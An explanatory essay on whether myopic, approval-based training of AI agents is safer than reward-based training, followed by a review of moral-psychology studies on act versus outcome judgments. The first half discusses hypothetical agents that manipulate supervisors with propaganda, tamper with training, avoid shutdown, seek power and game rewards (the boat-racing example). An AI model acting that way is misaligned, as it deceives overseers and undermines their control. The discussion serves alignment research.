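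Turner also pointed out that the conversion can fail if the reward depends only on situations. Such a reward can't distinguish a harmless lie from a harmless truth that leads to the same situation, but a rater with a rule against deception would distinguish them. Ngo's formula avoids this problem by letting the reward depend on the action, much as consequentializers count a lie as part of its own outcome.

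Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, accepted the conversion but questioned its use. He argued that approval already identifies which action deserves credit, and that converting it into reward discards this information, so the agent has to work it out again. Ngo agreed that this simple conversion would make training worse, but thought reward would work better than approval once supervisors could correct their early judgments by rewarding or penalising what happened later.

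The equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its training. Suppose an agent can raise its own score, but only in certain situations. Ordinary training would teach it to seek out those situations, while myopic training would at most teach it to raise its score when it was already in one. Ngo accepted this difference but did not think it mattered much, because an agent is unlikely to stumble upon a way to rewrite its training code. If it did tamper, it would probably be doing so deliberately, and the problem would be whatever had given it that intention. An agent is far more likely to stumble upon ways of influencing people than ways of rewriting its training code.

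### The supervisor who reads ahead

Ngo's main example of such influence is an agent that writes bestselling novels. To keep it from manipulating the supervisor, its developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor scores each paragraph before the agent writes the next. The agent still plans a whole novel, which is good but contains propaganda in favour of AI. The first paragraph is harmless, but to judge how much it contributes to a bestseller, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, including the propaganda. The propaganda influences them slightly, so they give the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Training thus reinforces the agent's planning to manipulate its supervisor, even though the supervisor has seen only one paragraph.

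A supervisor might be able to predict that the book will contain propaganda without predicting its content. Ngo replies that the propaganda could help the book sell, so the supervisor would have to study it closely enough to find out. The supervisor also cannot just disregard manipulative passages, because a supervisor who could recognise them in advance could also penalise them in ordinary training and would not need myopia.

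Ngo argues that if the supervisor's predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, they are also too vague to train the agent on anything that depends on detail. To approve of particular nuts and bolts for a rocket, the supervisor has to know months ahead that the rocket will need them. Ngo thinks engineering generally depends more on exact detail than persuasion does, so predictions good enough for the rocket would probably be good enough for the propaganda.

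This is the weakest part of the argument, because a supervisor could know the size of every bolt in a rocket without being able to imagine a persuasive paragraph. The supervisor could also approve a bolt because it matches an agreed blueprint, without predicting anything about the launch, although whoever drew up the blueprint would have had to make those predictions. Ngo allows that a supervisor's predictions might be accurate enough for engineering without transmitting manipulation, but thinks this is unlikely.

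### Judging without forecasting

Shah disputed the premise that raters have to predict. Ngo had written that people think by default about outcomes and how good they are, which did not match Shah's experience at all. Shah thought people mostly rely on learned habits and heuristics, and start predicting consequences only when they face something novel. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and Shah doubted that they usually reach that judgment by predicting the consequences. Psychologists have tested cases like this one, but Shah and Ngo were both relying on their impressions of how people think.

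Shah's exception for novel situations supports much of Ngo's argument. People have had a long time to form a view about killing patients for their organs, but not about an unfamiliar strategy for running a company or designing a drug, and Ngo has in mind agents that can devise such strategies. Habits may be enough when the rater already knows how to do the task and only has to steer the agent towards doing it. Ngo thought Shah was picturing tasks of this kind, and agreed that approval suits them. For harder tasks, he expected raters to predict an action's outcomes and judge how good those were, and he argued that it would then be simpler to look at the actual outcomes.

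Ngo said he would change his mind if somebody found a way to recognise and reward good steps in an agent's thinking without working out what they lead to. He thought this would be very hard, but that defenders of myopic training needed to make this sort of proposal.

Evan Hubinger thought that imitation already avoided the need to predict the results of the agent's actions. His example was a form of iterated amplification, Christiano's method for building an overseer that improves along with the agent. A person answers questions with the help of the current model, developers train the model on the result, and the process repeats with harder questions and the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes two ways to train the model. Developers can reward it for answers that the assisted person approves of, or train it to imitate the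 answers that person would give. With unlimited training, the imitating model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Hubinger argued that in the imitative version, the overseer never evaluates the model's actions. The overseer tries to find the best answer themselves, and a program measures how far the model's answer is from it. If the model writes a paragraph that would charm any overseer into approving it, the charm doesn't raise its score, because nobody reads the paragraph to decide on a score. The model loses points to the extent that the paragraph differs from what the overseer would have written.

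The overseer may still have forecast the results when choosing their own answer. An overseer who admits the delay to the client because they expect a lie to be discovered is forecasting, and a model that imitates them will inherit the benefits and errors of that forecast. Hubinger argues that the model's draft can't influence the forecast, because the overseer isn't reading the draft when forecasting. Ngo's novelist would lose its chance to manipulate the supervisor, even if the supervisor planned every book by imagining how readers would react.

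Ngo called this a reasonable point and added a note about it to his argument, but he did not expect imitative amplification to compete with other methods. He also asked why the model would try to stay close to the overseer instead of adopting the overseer's goal, since copying someone's decisions well may involve copying how they think. An agent that had adopted the goal would give the same answers in training as one trying to stay close to the overseer.

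Imitation also avoids Ngo's argument partly by giving up approval, since measuring the distance between two answers doesn't involve judging either one good. Hubinger notes that a person could give an approval score with the same effect by deciding what they would have done before seeing the model's answer, and then scoring how close it came. But this rater would have to mark down an answer better than their own. Ordinary approval can reward such an answer, because people may recognise good ideas that they could not have produced. However, Hubinger also notes that it directly rewards a model for fooling the person, for instance with an idea that seems compelling until somebody tries it.

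### How far an error spreads

Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training makes supervision harder and that it need not produce short-sighted thinking. He defended myopic training mainly by arguing that small errors in approval are unlikely to encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in reward can. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Shah thought this would not have happened with approval, because a person watching would not have approved of the circling.

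Discounting helps explain the difference. Suppose finishing the race is worth 1, and the designers mistakenly give a reward of 0.2 each time the boat takes an action it can repeat forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, repeating that action is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent has a reason to abandon the race and go where it can circle. If a rater overrates one turn by 0.2, only the score for that turn changes. The agent still avoids the turn if the rater would otherwise score another action more than 0.2 higher, and it has no reason to seek out places where the rater makes mistakes.

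This advantage shrinks if the rater predicts outcomes. Suppose the rater wrongly believes that circling is worth 2 and scores each action by the value it leads to. Every turn towards the circling place gets a higher score, and the agent learns to go there. The mistake spreads from the destination back to the actions that lead to it, as in ordinary training, but through the rater's predictions instead of the algorithm. In a related objection to Shah, Ngo argued that a small error in how somebody produces approval can affect many scores, so the number of affected situations is a poor measure of the error's size.

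Ngo illustrated the argument with an agent that collects berries. If the agent is rewarded for the number of berries, it has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it to collect more. If it is instead rewarded for a supervisor's approval, it learns to do the same things when the supervisor approves of whatever they expect to lead to more berries and predicts correctly. Ngo accepted that most approval functions might be safe, but thought this would not help if none of the safe ones produced the behaviour people want.

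Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo answered that a supervisor who was watching that carefully could also penalise the attempt in ordinary training. He thought myopic training might be useful for forcing supervisors to pay attention, but doubted that anyone would accept its disadvantages for that reason. Shah's remaining claim was that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards, which would need to be tested experimentally.

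Turner compared two agents that might give him a fun day. An agent maximising a reward for Turner's fun might take over the world to secure that reward, and he would not enjoy the result. Another agent might take the actions that Turner approves of because he thinks they'll lead to a fun adventure. For this agent to seize power, Turner would have to approve of each step, and his largely separate judgments would have to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo denied that the judgments were separate, because Turner would be asking the same question about every step. If gaining power helps bring about a fun adventure, a rater who predicts well will see that it helps each time. Turner still thought that such an agent might manipulate him in the short term without seeking power in the long term.

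A rater with a rule against acquiring power would block each step wherever it led. If Turner's judgments depend only on forecasts, they are likely to share mistakes, and Ngo's reply succeeds. If some of them follow rules about the actions themselves, he can reject a step even when he expects it to lead to an excellent day. Ngo would add that a reward function can contain the same rule.

Abram Demski sympathized with both sides. He agreed with Ngo that it means little to call training myopic because of surface features like the discount factor. Someone could train an agent, one step at a time, to copy a far-sighted agent, and the copy would be no safer than the original. But Demski also thought that having a person judge each step could add real protection. A berry-collecting agent gets no approval for building something to fool its judge, even though an agent seeking future approval might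 find this worth doing.

Demski therefore suggested that a useful definition of myopic training should cover only training in which small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. In amplification, independent mistakes in individual answers would be acceptable, but a wrong conclusion about human values that fed into many other answers would not. He did not know how to turn this into a full definition.

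Charlie Steiner saw myopia as one of several ways to make an AI less of an agent, meaning something that chooses actions for their predicted consequences. If its designers could remove all prediction beyond some point in time, the AI would not act like an agent towards anything later. But Steiner noted that predictions can also enter implicitly, because an AI that models a person who thinks about the future may choose actions for the consequences that person predicts. This supports Ngo's claim that forecasts bring the old incentives back, but only for the consequences that raters actually forecast.

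### What Ngo and Shah agreed on

Towards the end of the exchange, Shah suggested that their main disagreement was whether people can give approval other than by estimating how good an action's consequences are. Ngo broadly agreed. This question is whether the forecasting claim holds for approval that is good enough to train a capable agent.

Shah thought the answer depended on whether the overseer was more capable than the agent. If people trained an agent more intelligent than themselves, they would probably have to judge its actions by the results. But he expected the overseer to be more intelligent than the agent, which is what amplification and debate are meant to ensure. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and Shah counted the judge and one system together as the overseer of the other. Such an overseer would be too slow to do the work itself. An agent trained on its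 approval could still surpass any unaided person, and come up with strategies that the overseer would have found but hadn't.

Chess shows why ability could make a difference. A master can often reject a beginner's move at a glance, because they have learned from thousands of games what bad moves look like. Another beginner would have to work out what happens next, and might get it wrong. If the beginner becomes stronger than the master, the master's quick judgments of their moves are no longer reliable, and the surest way to find out whether a surprising move was good is to continue the game.

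However, Ngo had also assumed a supervisor more intelligent than the agent, so this assumption does not settle the dispute. An overseer may be more capable only because it predicts better. A chess program that searches 20 moves ahead can judge a beginner's moves very well, but it does so by forecasting. The dispute therefore depends on how the stronger overseer reaches its verdicts. Ngo said that the answer would depend on what really happens during amplification, and that he needed to think more about it.

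### An imagined judge

People who are proud of their own honesty may already have another way of giving approval without estimating its consequences. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (March 2026) tries to separate Christiano's idea from amplification, which he has never expected to work very well. He starts from a comparison in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018). An AI that maximises the output of a function can get a high score by editing the function. But if it instead evaluates each plan with the function as it is now, a plan to edit the function usually gets a low score, so the AI rejects it. In approval-directed agents, a person takes the function's place. That person would not approve of a plan to brainwash them, even if they might approve of everything afterwards.

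Byrnes illustrates this with a man called Alex, who greatly admires an honest man called Hugh and would love to have his approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan then seems bad to Alex, even though it would work, and he is less likely to carry it out. Other motives may still outweigh this one.

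Alex expects the plan to succeed, so if his verdict were a forecast of Hugh's approval, he would like the plan. Instead, he dislikes it. The imagined Hugh must know what the plan would bring about to recognise it as a trick. So Alex has to predict the plan's results, but he doesn't judge the plan by how pleased Hugh will eventually be.

Alex may just be afraid of being caught. A longer essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), considers this possibility through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist infers that honesty depends on some chance of discovery, and that a superintelligent AI would stop being honest once it could make discovery practically impossible. The optimist replies that Byrnes also dreads being caught in lies that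 the other person would hardly mind, yet he barely minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about how people will react. People can also take pride in what a cartoon character would think of them, although the character will never learn what they did.

This is one person's introspection, but the comparison is good because it varies the expected reaction separately from the honesty. Byrnes concludes that some such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He doubts that training on a particular person's approval would achieve this. Such training would reward whatever Hugh approves of, which may include some dishonest behavior, so an AI could more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest.

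Byrnes leaves two problems open, both of which Demski raised in 2018. The first is whether anyone can trust the imagined judge. A real person could not inspect the billions or trillions of plans that an advanced AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute, whose judgments may come to differ from the person's. One commenter asked what would correct an imagined judge that approved the wrong things. Byrnes's longer essay describes a dilemma. If developers keep updating the judge with new verdicts, new technologies will eventually create situations where those verdicts no longer match what the developers intended. If they stop updating it, the AI's understanding of the world will change until the old verdicts no longer mean what they used to.

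The second problem is how such an AI could compete with systems that plan ahead. The judge is now part of the AI's thinking, so the judge's ignorance limits what the AI can do. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The imagined Hugh has no idea what these are, so he can't say whether exploring them is a good plan. Byrnes does not know how to solve either problem. The AI could run the experiment to find out whether the resonances are useful, but it would be learning from the result instead of from Hugh.

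## Judging the act and judging the result

Psychologists have studied a question close to the one that divided Ngo and Shah, mostly with stories in which someone harms one person to save several others. They have found signs that people attach value directly to some acts, even acts they know to be harmless. People may have learned these values from what similar acts did before, but the values are not forecasts of what an act will do this time.

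### Four kinds of moral judgment

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews studies that measured moral judgment in very different ways. Some had participants judge whether an act was bad, and others whether it was permissible, wrong or blameworthy. Malle sorts these judgments into four kinds, and an approval label could express any of them.

| Kind of judgment | What people usually judge | What a negative mark on the concealing email could mean |
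|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anything at all | This email is bad |
| Norm judgment | A deliberate act that nobody has performed yet | The assistant must not send it |
| Wrongness judgment | A deliberate act that someone has performed | It was wrong to write it |
| Blame judgment | Someone's part in an act or its outcome | The assistant is to blame for misleading the client |

Evaluations are the fastest moral judgments and need the least information. A judgment of wrongness usually depends on the agent's reasons. For example, it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame draws on the most information, including the outcome and whether the agent could have prevented it.

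A rater who reads a draft before it goes out is well placed to make a norm judgment, such as whether an action is permissible. Consequences seem to influence these judgments more than they influence judgments of wrongness. Malle describes an experiment about diverting a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one. In one group, 65 percent of participants said this was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 percent of a second group should have called it wrong, but 49 percent did. Participants explained their answers about permissibility mainly by good or bad consequences, while those who judged wrongness referred more to norms and to the agent's state of mind. Malle also cites studies that found hardly any difference between the two questions.

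This gives Ngo some support, although people's explanations may not describe how they reached their verdicts. Malle also warns that questions about approval and disapproval may measure general discomfort, or a sense that something is weird, instead of moral judgment. The rater who dislikes the phrase "proceeding as planned" may be reacting in this way.

In another experiment that Malle describes, participants saw single words and had up to 800 milliseconds to decide whether each named a morally wrong act. They took 555 milliseconds on average and misjudged roughly one word in ten. They can hardly have worked through the consequences of each act so quickly. But the words named familiar kinds of acts, and a rater who reads a whole email has longer to think about its effects.

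### Values stored for acts

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that people judge acts partly with the mechanisms they use to learn which actions bring rewards. Crockett proposed a very similar theory the same year in *Models of morality*. Both borrowed the distinction between model-based and model-free systems from reinforcement learning.

A model-based system uses a causal model of the world. Crockett describes it as building a decision tree, with branches for each available action and its possible consequences, and then searching for the action that leads to the best outcomes. A rater who weighs the chance that a client will discover the delay is doing something like this. The method responds well to new information, but searching a large tree takes too much work.

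A model-free system has no tree. It stores a value for each action in each kind of situation and favours the action with the highest value. When an action brings a result, the stored value moves part of the way towards it:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves.

Suppose emails containing "proceeding as planned" have so often ended in a lost account, worth −4, that a rater's stored value for the phrase has reached −4. The firm then hires more staff. From now on the phrase is true whenever it appears, and the emails please clients, which is worth 4. At α = 0.2 the rater's stored value catches up slowly:

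| Good results since the change | Stored value | Value from an up-to-date causal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | −2.4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 4 |

A rater who relies on the stored value will keep rejecting these emails until they have seen four good results. They may never see any, because the firm doesn't send the emails they reject. The stored value would then stay at −4 no matter how much the firm had improved.

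The −4 is an outdated summary of what happened to earlier clients, so a rater who judges by it fits the habit claim, not the forecasting claim. Rats can behave similarly. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for food. If a brain lesion kept the model-based system from guiding their behaviour, they still pressed the lever when they were full.

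Stored values can also reflect results that arrive much later. In temporal difference learning, an action takes on part of the value of whatever it leads to. Suppose a kind of email brings no reward itself but usually leads to a tense phone call, which has a stored value of −4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the email's value moves towards 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 each time a call follows. A rater who has learned this value gives feedback that reflects the phone call without thinking about the call, but only because similar emails have led to similar calls before.

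The theory also has to explain how people come to dislike acts they have never performed, such as pushing someone off a bridge. Cushman and Crockett both suggest that people learn by watching others. Crockett adds that the model-based system may train the model-free one by simulation, so that imagined results change an act's stored value much as real ones would. If so, a rater's immediate dislike of an email could come from a forecast they made months ago.

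### Forecasts that stop early

The third system in Crockett's theory is Pavlovian and produces automatic approach and withdrawal. People learn what to expect harm from, but their response is fixed, like a reflex. One common response to expected harm is to hold back from acting. Crockett compares the three systems to experts who each vote for an action. Each system assigns the action a value, and the higher the total, the more likely the person is to choose it.

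According to Ayars, about 90 percent of people think it is wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five workers. People are more willing to drop him onto the track by flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor. In the theory's explanation, the model-based system favours both acts because one person dies instead of five. But the stored values count only against pushing, because pushing people has usually led to distress or punishment and flipping switches has not. Physical contact may also make people expect screams and gore, which would strengthen the reflex to hold back.

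The reflex can respond to a prediction, so a verdict may depend on a forecast without being reasoned from it. Crockett uses this to explain why people object more to harming someone as a means than as a side effect. In the trapdoor case, the man's body stops the trolley. People object less to a variant in which the switch sends the trolley onto a side track where he happens to be standing. Crockett suggests that people prune the decision tree, following each branch until they reach something horrible and then giving less weight to everything on that branch.

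Suppose saving five lives is worth 5, the man's death is worth −1, and pruning halves the weight of a branch that contains a death. On the side track, the death has its own branch, so flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, saving the five depends on the death, so both are on one branch and flipping the switch is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. Without pruning, it would be worth 4 in both cases. A person who starts to forecast the results but stops at the first bad one might therefore object to the trapdoor and seem to be following a rule against using people.

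### Pretending to do harm

If people disliked acts only for their expected results, they would not mind an act they know will hurt nobody. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Simulating Murder* (2012) with 108 participants in three groups. The first group performed five pretend attacks. They hit a man's shin with a hammer while he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and struck a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched an experimenter do these things. The third made similar but innocent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. The experimenters stressed that the actions were pretend and gave participants a minute to think about each one beforehand.

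Cushman and colleagues measured how much participants' blood vessels constricted, which tends to accompany unpleasant stress. Before an action, resistance to blood flow averaged 75 units above its resting level in people about to perform a pretend attack, compared with 34 in those about to watch one and 29 in those about to make an innocent movement. The difference was already there before anyone had performed or watched any of the actions.

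The people who watched could imagine an injured baby as easily as those who held the doll, so if the thought of the injury caused the reaction, it should have been about as strong in both groups. The result therefore suggests that performing the act was itself unpleasant. But someone holding a hammer might also worry about missing the pipe, and would feel more responsible than someone watching. The two groups also reported similar increases in negative emotion, and Cushman and colleagues excluded 33 participants from the physiological results because of equipment failures, experimenters' mistakes or implausible readings.

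### From aversion to condemnation

The participants did not say whether the pretend attacks were wrong, so the experiment is not direct evidence about disapproval. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people use their own aversions to judge others. On this view, people condemn a stranger who stabs someone because they themselves would hate how stabbing someone would feel.

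Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, compared aversion to the act itself with concern for the victim. They measured aversion to acts by asking people how upset they would be to do something violent but harmless, such as stabbing another actor with a stage knife. They measured aversion to outcomes by asking how upsetting it would be to see someone in pain, for instance after stepping on broken glass. Participants also judged dilemmas in which killing or harming one person would save several.

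In the first experiment, with 330 participants, both aversions predicted condemnation about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 for acts and 0.34 for outcomes. Answering the questions just before the dilemmas might have influenced people's verdicts, so the second experiment used 93 people who had judged the dilemmas two to three years earlier. The correlation was 0.31 for acts but only 0.18 for outcomes. In the third, separate groups of 73 answered each set of questions, hidden among many others, and the correlations were 0.49 for acts and 0.15 for outcomes. The correlations for outcomes in the second and third experiments were not statistically significant. Patil (2015), in *Trait psychopathy and utilitarian moral judgement*, also uses aversion to acts to help explain why people with more psychopathic traits accept such sacrifices more readily.

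These dilemmas don't show that people ignore results. Somebody suffers whatever the agent does, so a person who hates suffering has a reason to reject each option. Miller and colleagues removed this conflict in their fifth experiment, which concerned a terminally ill man named John who asks someone to kill him. They listed 23 methods, including a pill, a pillow over the face and a shot to the head. One group rated how wrong it would be to kill John in each way, and another rated how much he would suffer. A third group imagined acting out each method on a film set where nobody could get hurt, and rated how upsetting this would be.

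The ratings of suffering and of upset were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13, but each correlated strongly with wrongness, at 0.68 for suffering and 0.66 for upset. Together they accounted for 79 percent of the differences in average wrongness between methods, with nearly equal weight on each.

Participants knew that John would die, but nobody told them how painful each method was. Those who judged painful methods more harshly therefore seem to have had some expectation of how much he would suffer, which supports the forecasting claim. Distaste for the act had a separate effect of about the same size. However, because these are averages across people and the three ratings came from different groups, they can't show whether any one person weighed both or whether some judged by the act and others by the pain. An AI model trained on a large pool of such verdicts would learn the mixture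 either way.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge another way to read their results. Thinking of an act may automatically bring to mind the harm that usually follows, and this idea of harm may be what people find unpleasant. A participant could know that the stage knife is safe and still briefly imagine a wound. Whether this counts as a forecast depends partly on how the word is defined, since the participant does not believe anyone will get hurt.

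Deciding what kind of act one is judging can also require a forecast. Miller and colleagues suggest that people have aversions to broad types of act, such as murder, as well as to particular movements. In their fourth experiment, aversion to pretend violence correlated with verdicts both on dilemmas involving direct violence (0.38) and on dilemmas without it (0.31). They distinguish disliking harm from disliking doing harm. But even someone who only dislikes doing harm has to know whether an act will be harmful, since giving a patient a drug, for example, is poisoning only if the drug will make them ill.

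Rules differ in how much prediction they require. A rule against causing harm requires the rater to predict what the act will cause, but a rule against deception does not.

### Aversive but not wrong

Ayars thinks that aversion cannot fully explain moral condemnation, because people dislike many acts that they do not consider wrong. In Ayars's example, Sam has coffee in the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam expected a pleasant morning, so the prediction error is huge, and he may start avoiding cafés. But he would not view other people in cafés with moral suspicion. Ayars makes the same point about *Simulating Murder*, whose participants surely did not think it wrong to hit a doll against a table.

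Ayars suggests that people condemn an act only if they also recognise that it breaks a norm. Aversion may still make the breach seem serious. This would also explain the correlations in the dilemmas differently. People who care a lot about rules against violence may condemn the killing and also dislike anything that resembles breaking those rules, such as using a stage knife.

Miller and colleagues had considered whether moral judgments might cause the aversion. They replied that people judged the more painful ways of killing John to be more wrong, but did not find them much more upsetting to act out. If the judgments caused the aversion, those methods should have been much more upsetting too. This is a good reply to the idea that aversion simply depends on how wrong people judge an act to be overall, but it is weaker against Ayars's version, in which the aversion could follow a specific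 rule, such as one against stabbing.

Ayars's objection is weaker against approval labels, because a rater can mark an email as bad without thinking it morally wrong. If Sam were rating cafés, his aversion alone could lower the scores, and a system trained on those scores would learn to avoid cafés.

Ayars also argues that there is little evidence for one of the theory's predictions. If condemnation comes from stored values, people with worse experiences of pushing should condemn the footbridge killing more. Boys generally fight more than girls and see more violence on screen, so Ayars argues that, on this theory, men should condemn the killing more than women. But in a study of 8,778 people that Ayars cites, men accepted such killings slightly more often. The study also found little difference between cultures or levels of education, although exposure to violence varies with both. Children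 as young as three already condemn the killing. People also object just as much if the agent pushes the man with a long pole, which is an unusual way to hurt someone.

The comparison between men and women may be a weaker test than it seems, because a stored value tracks the average result of an act, not how often someone has experienced it. If every result is −4, the formula above moves a value from 0 to −3.6 after ten experiences and to −4.0 after a hundred. If learning is this fast, ten times as much exposure makes little difference. Ayars considers a similar reply, that a small amount of experience almost everyone has may be enough, but points out that it needs its own evidence. A better test would compare people for whom pushing had turned out differently, or raters who expect the same results from an email but had different experiences with earlier ones.

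A third objection concerns harm as a means. Cushman argues that the goal of harming a person has led to worse results in the past than the goal of diverting a train. Ayars replies that someone who diverts a train onto a person also harms them knowingly. Cushman's explanation therefore works only if intended harm has had worse results than harm the agent merely foresaw, but in everyday life people get punished for both. The objection applies less to Crockett, who explains the difference by pruning.

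### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

If Ayars is right about norms, researchers need a way to measure how much people rely on them. The footbridge dilemma is a poor measure because someone who refuses to push the man may be following a norm against killing, but may also care little about the five workers or prefer not to get involved. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate these explanations by estimating a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

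The method uses four types of dilemma. A norm either forbids an action or requires it, and the benefits of the action are either greater or smaller than its costs. The model describes each answer as if it came from a series of steps. With probability C, the person chooses the option with better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, they follow the norm. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. In a dilemma like the footbridge, where the norm forbids an action with greater benefits than costs, the probability of choosing to act is therefore

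C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

Ann and Ben are two invented people who both have C = 0.2. Ann ignores norms and strongly prefers to do nothing, so N = 0 and I = 0.75. Ben follows norms half the time when consequences don't determine his choice, and otherwise has no preference between acting and not acting, so N = 0.5 and I = 0.5. The table shows how often each would choose to act.

| Dilemma | Ann | Ben |
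|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the action, benefits greater than costs | 40% | 40% |
| Norm forbids the action, benefits smaller than costs | 20% | 20% |
| Norm requires the action, benefits greater than costs | 40% | 80% |
| Norm requires the action, benefits smaller than costs | 20% | 60% |

In dilemmas like the footbridge, Ann and Ben would both look like rule-followers 60 percent of the time, so these dilemmas cannot distinguish them. Only the dilemmas in which a norm requires action show that Ann does not care about norms. Similarly, a rater who prefers inaction might reject many drafts without applying a rule or making a forecast, because rejecting a draft usually leaves things as they are. To check for this, a company could include cases where doing nothing breaks a rule, such as a draft email that warns a client about a fault the firm has promised to report.

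Gawronski and colleagues used the model in eight studies of how gender, mental load, the wording of the question and psychopathy affect moral judgments. They concluded that psychologists should reassess some of their main assumptions about these dilemmas. *Beyond Trolleyology*, by Gawronski and Ng, reviews later findings from the model, which uses plausible dilemmas based on real events instead of trolley problems.

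The estimates depend on classifying the dilemmas correctly. If a participant doubts that the benefits will occur, or does not see a norm where the researchers do, this different reading of the story can appear in the estimates as a difference in values. Critics have raised this problem and have also questioned the fixed order of the steps. A high C would also be limited evidence for the forecasting claim. It would show that people use consequences when the story describes them, but a rater who reads an email to a client usually has to work them out.

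People can follow a norm and still notice the results. In the three studies of *Dual processes and moral conflict*, participants judged dilemmas while doing a demanding second task. The norm and the better outcome pointed to different choices in some dilemmas and to the same choice in others. People who sided with the norm were less confident and found the decision harder when the two conflicted, and the second task did not weaken this effect. They apparently noticed the better outcome quickly but still followed the norm.

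## Which comes first, the forecast or the verdict

Researchers who use moral dilemmas usually assume that participants accept the facts of the story. In the footbridge story, the heavy man's body will stop the trolley and save five workers, so refusing to push him looks like a refusal to judge the act by its results. But some participants may doubt that one man could stop a trolley, and refuse because they expect six deaths instead of five. Their refusal would then come from a forecast, although it looks like obedience to a rule.

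A person may refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley because they predict that it wouldn't work. Another person may find pushing him repugnant and conclude, for that reason, that it wouldn't work. Both would give the same verdict and the same prediction, and psychologists have found evidence of both kinds of reasoning.

### Doubting the story

In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) asked 84 people about 18 common dilemmas, all adjusted so that killing one person would save five. Nine were "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, in which the agent typically harms the victim directly, and nine were "impersonal", like diverting the trolley with a switch. Participants chose the option they thought morally better and then estimated four probabilities. They judged how likely the five were to survive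 and the victim to die if the agent killed, and how likely the intended victim was to survive and the five to die if the agent refused.

The stories said that the victim "will" die and the five "will" survive, yet participants treated the five's survival after the killing as certain in only 13.6 percent of their ratings. They treated the victim's death as certain more often, in 37.8 percent.

The table gives the average estimates for five of the dilemmas. One is the transplant case, Shah's example of a killing that people usually reject without predicting the consequences. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how many more of the six people would be expected to live if the agent killed.

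| Dilemma | Chose to kill | Five survive if agent kills | One dies if agent kills | One survives if agent refuses | Five die if agent refuses | Expected gain in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (impersonal) | 55% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 2.45 |
| Bikers (impersonal) | 51% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 66.6% | 63.5% | 1.36 |
| Crying baby (personal) | 62% | 67.5% | 74.6% | 42.8% | 81.1% | 2.26 |
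| Footbridge (personal) | 24% | 68.5% | 86.4% | 86.8% | 74.5% | 1.42 |
| Transplant (personal) | 23% | 70.2% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 74.6% | 1.50 |

If participants had believed the stories, the last column would be 4 in every row, because killing would leave five people alive and refusing would leave one. By their own estimates, killing the transplant patient leaves 5 × 0.702 + 0.105 = 3.6 people alive and refusing leaves 5 × 0.254 + 0.842 = 2.1. Of the participants, 54.8 percent were certain that the patient would die, but only 10.7 percent were certain that the organs would save the five.

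Expectations seem to matter even when the killing is direct. In the crying baby dilemma, someone hiding with others from soldiers could smother a baby whose cries would give them away. Participants thought the baby would probably die anyway, and 62 percent chose to kill it, a higher share than in the switch dilemma.

But expected lives can't fully explain participants' choices. The expected gain from killing is slightly smaller in the bikers dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma, yet about twice as many participants chose to kill. And 77 percent rejected the transplant, although on average they expected it to save lives. Some participants could have expected no gain despite the average, so Shou and colleagues also calculated the expected number of lives from each participant's answers, and found that some had not chosen the option that was better by their own estimates.

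They then estimated how strongly each belief went with the choice, measuring confidence in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers spread around the average. Participants who were one standard deviation more confident that the five would survive had roughly double the odds of choosing to kill. Doubling the odds would raise a 24 percent chance of choosing to push the man to about 40 percent. The same increase in confidence that the five would otherwise die multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Participants were less willing to kill if they were surer that the victim would die, or that the victim would live if left alone.

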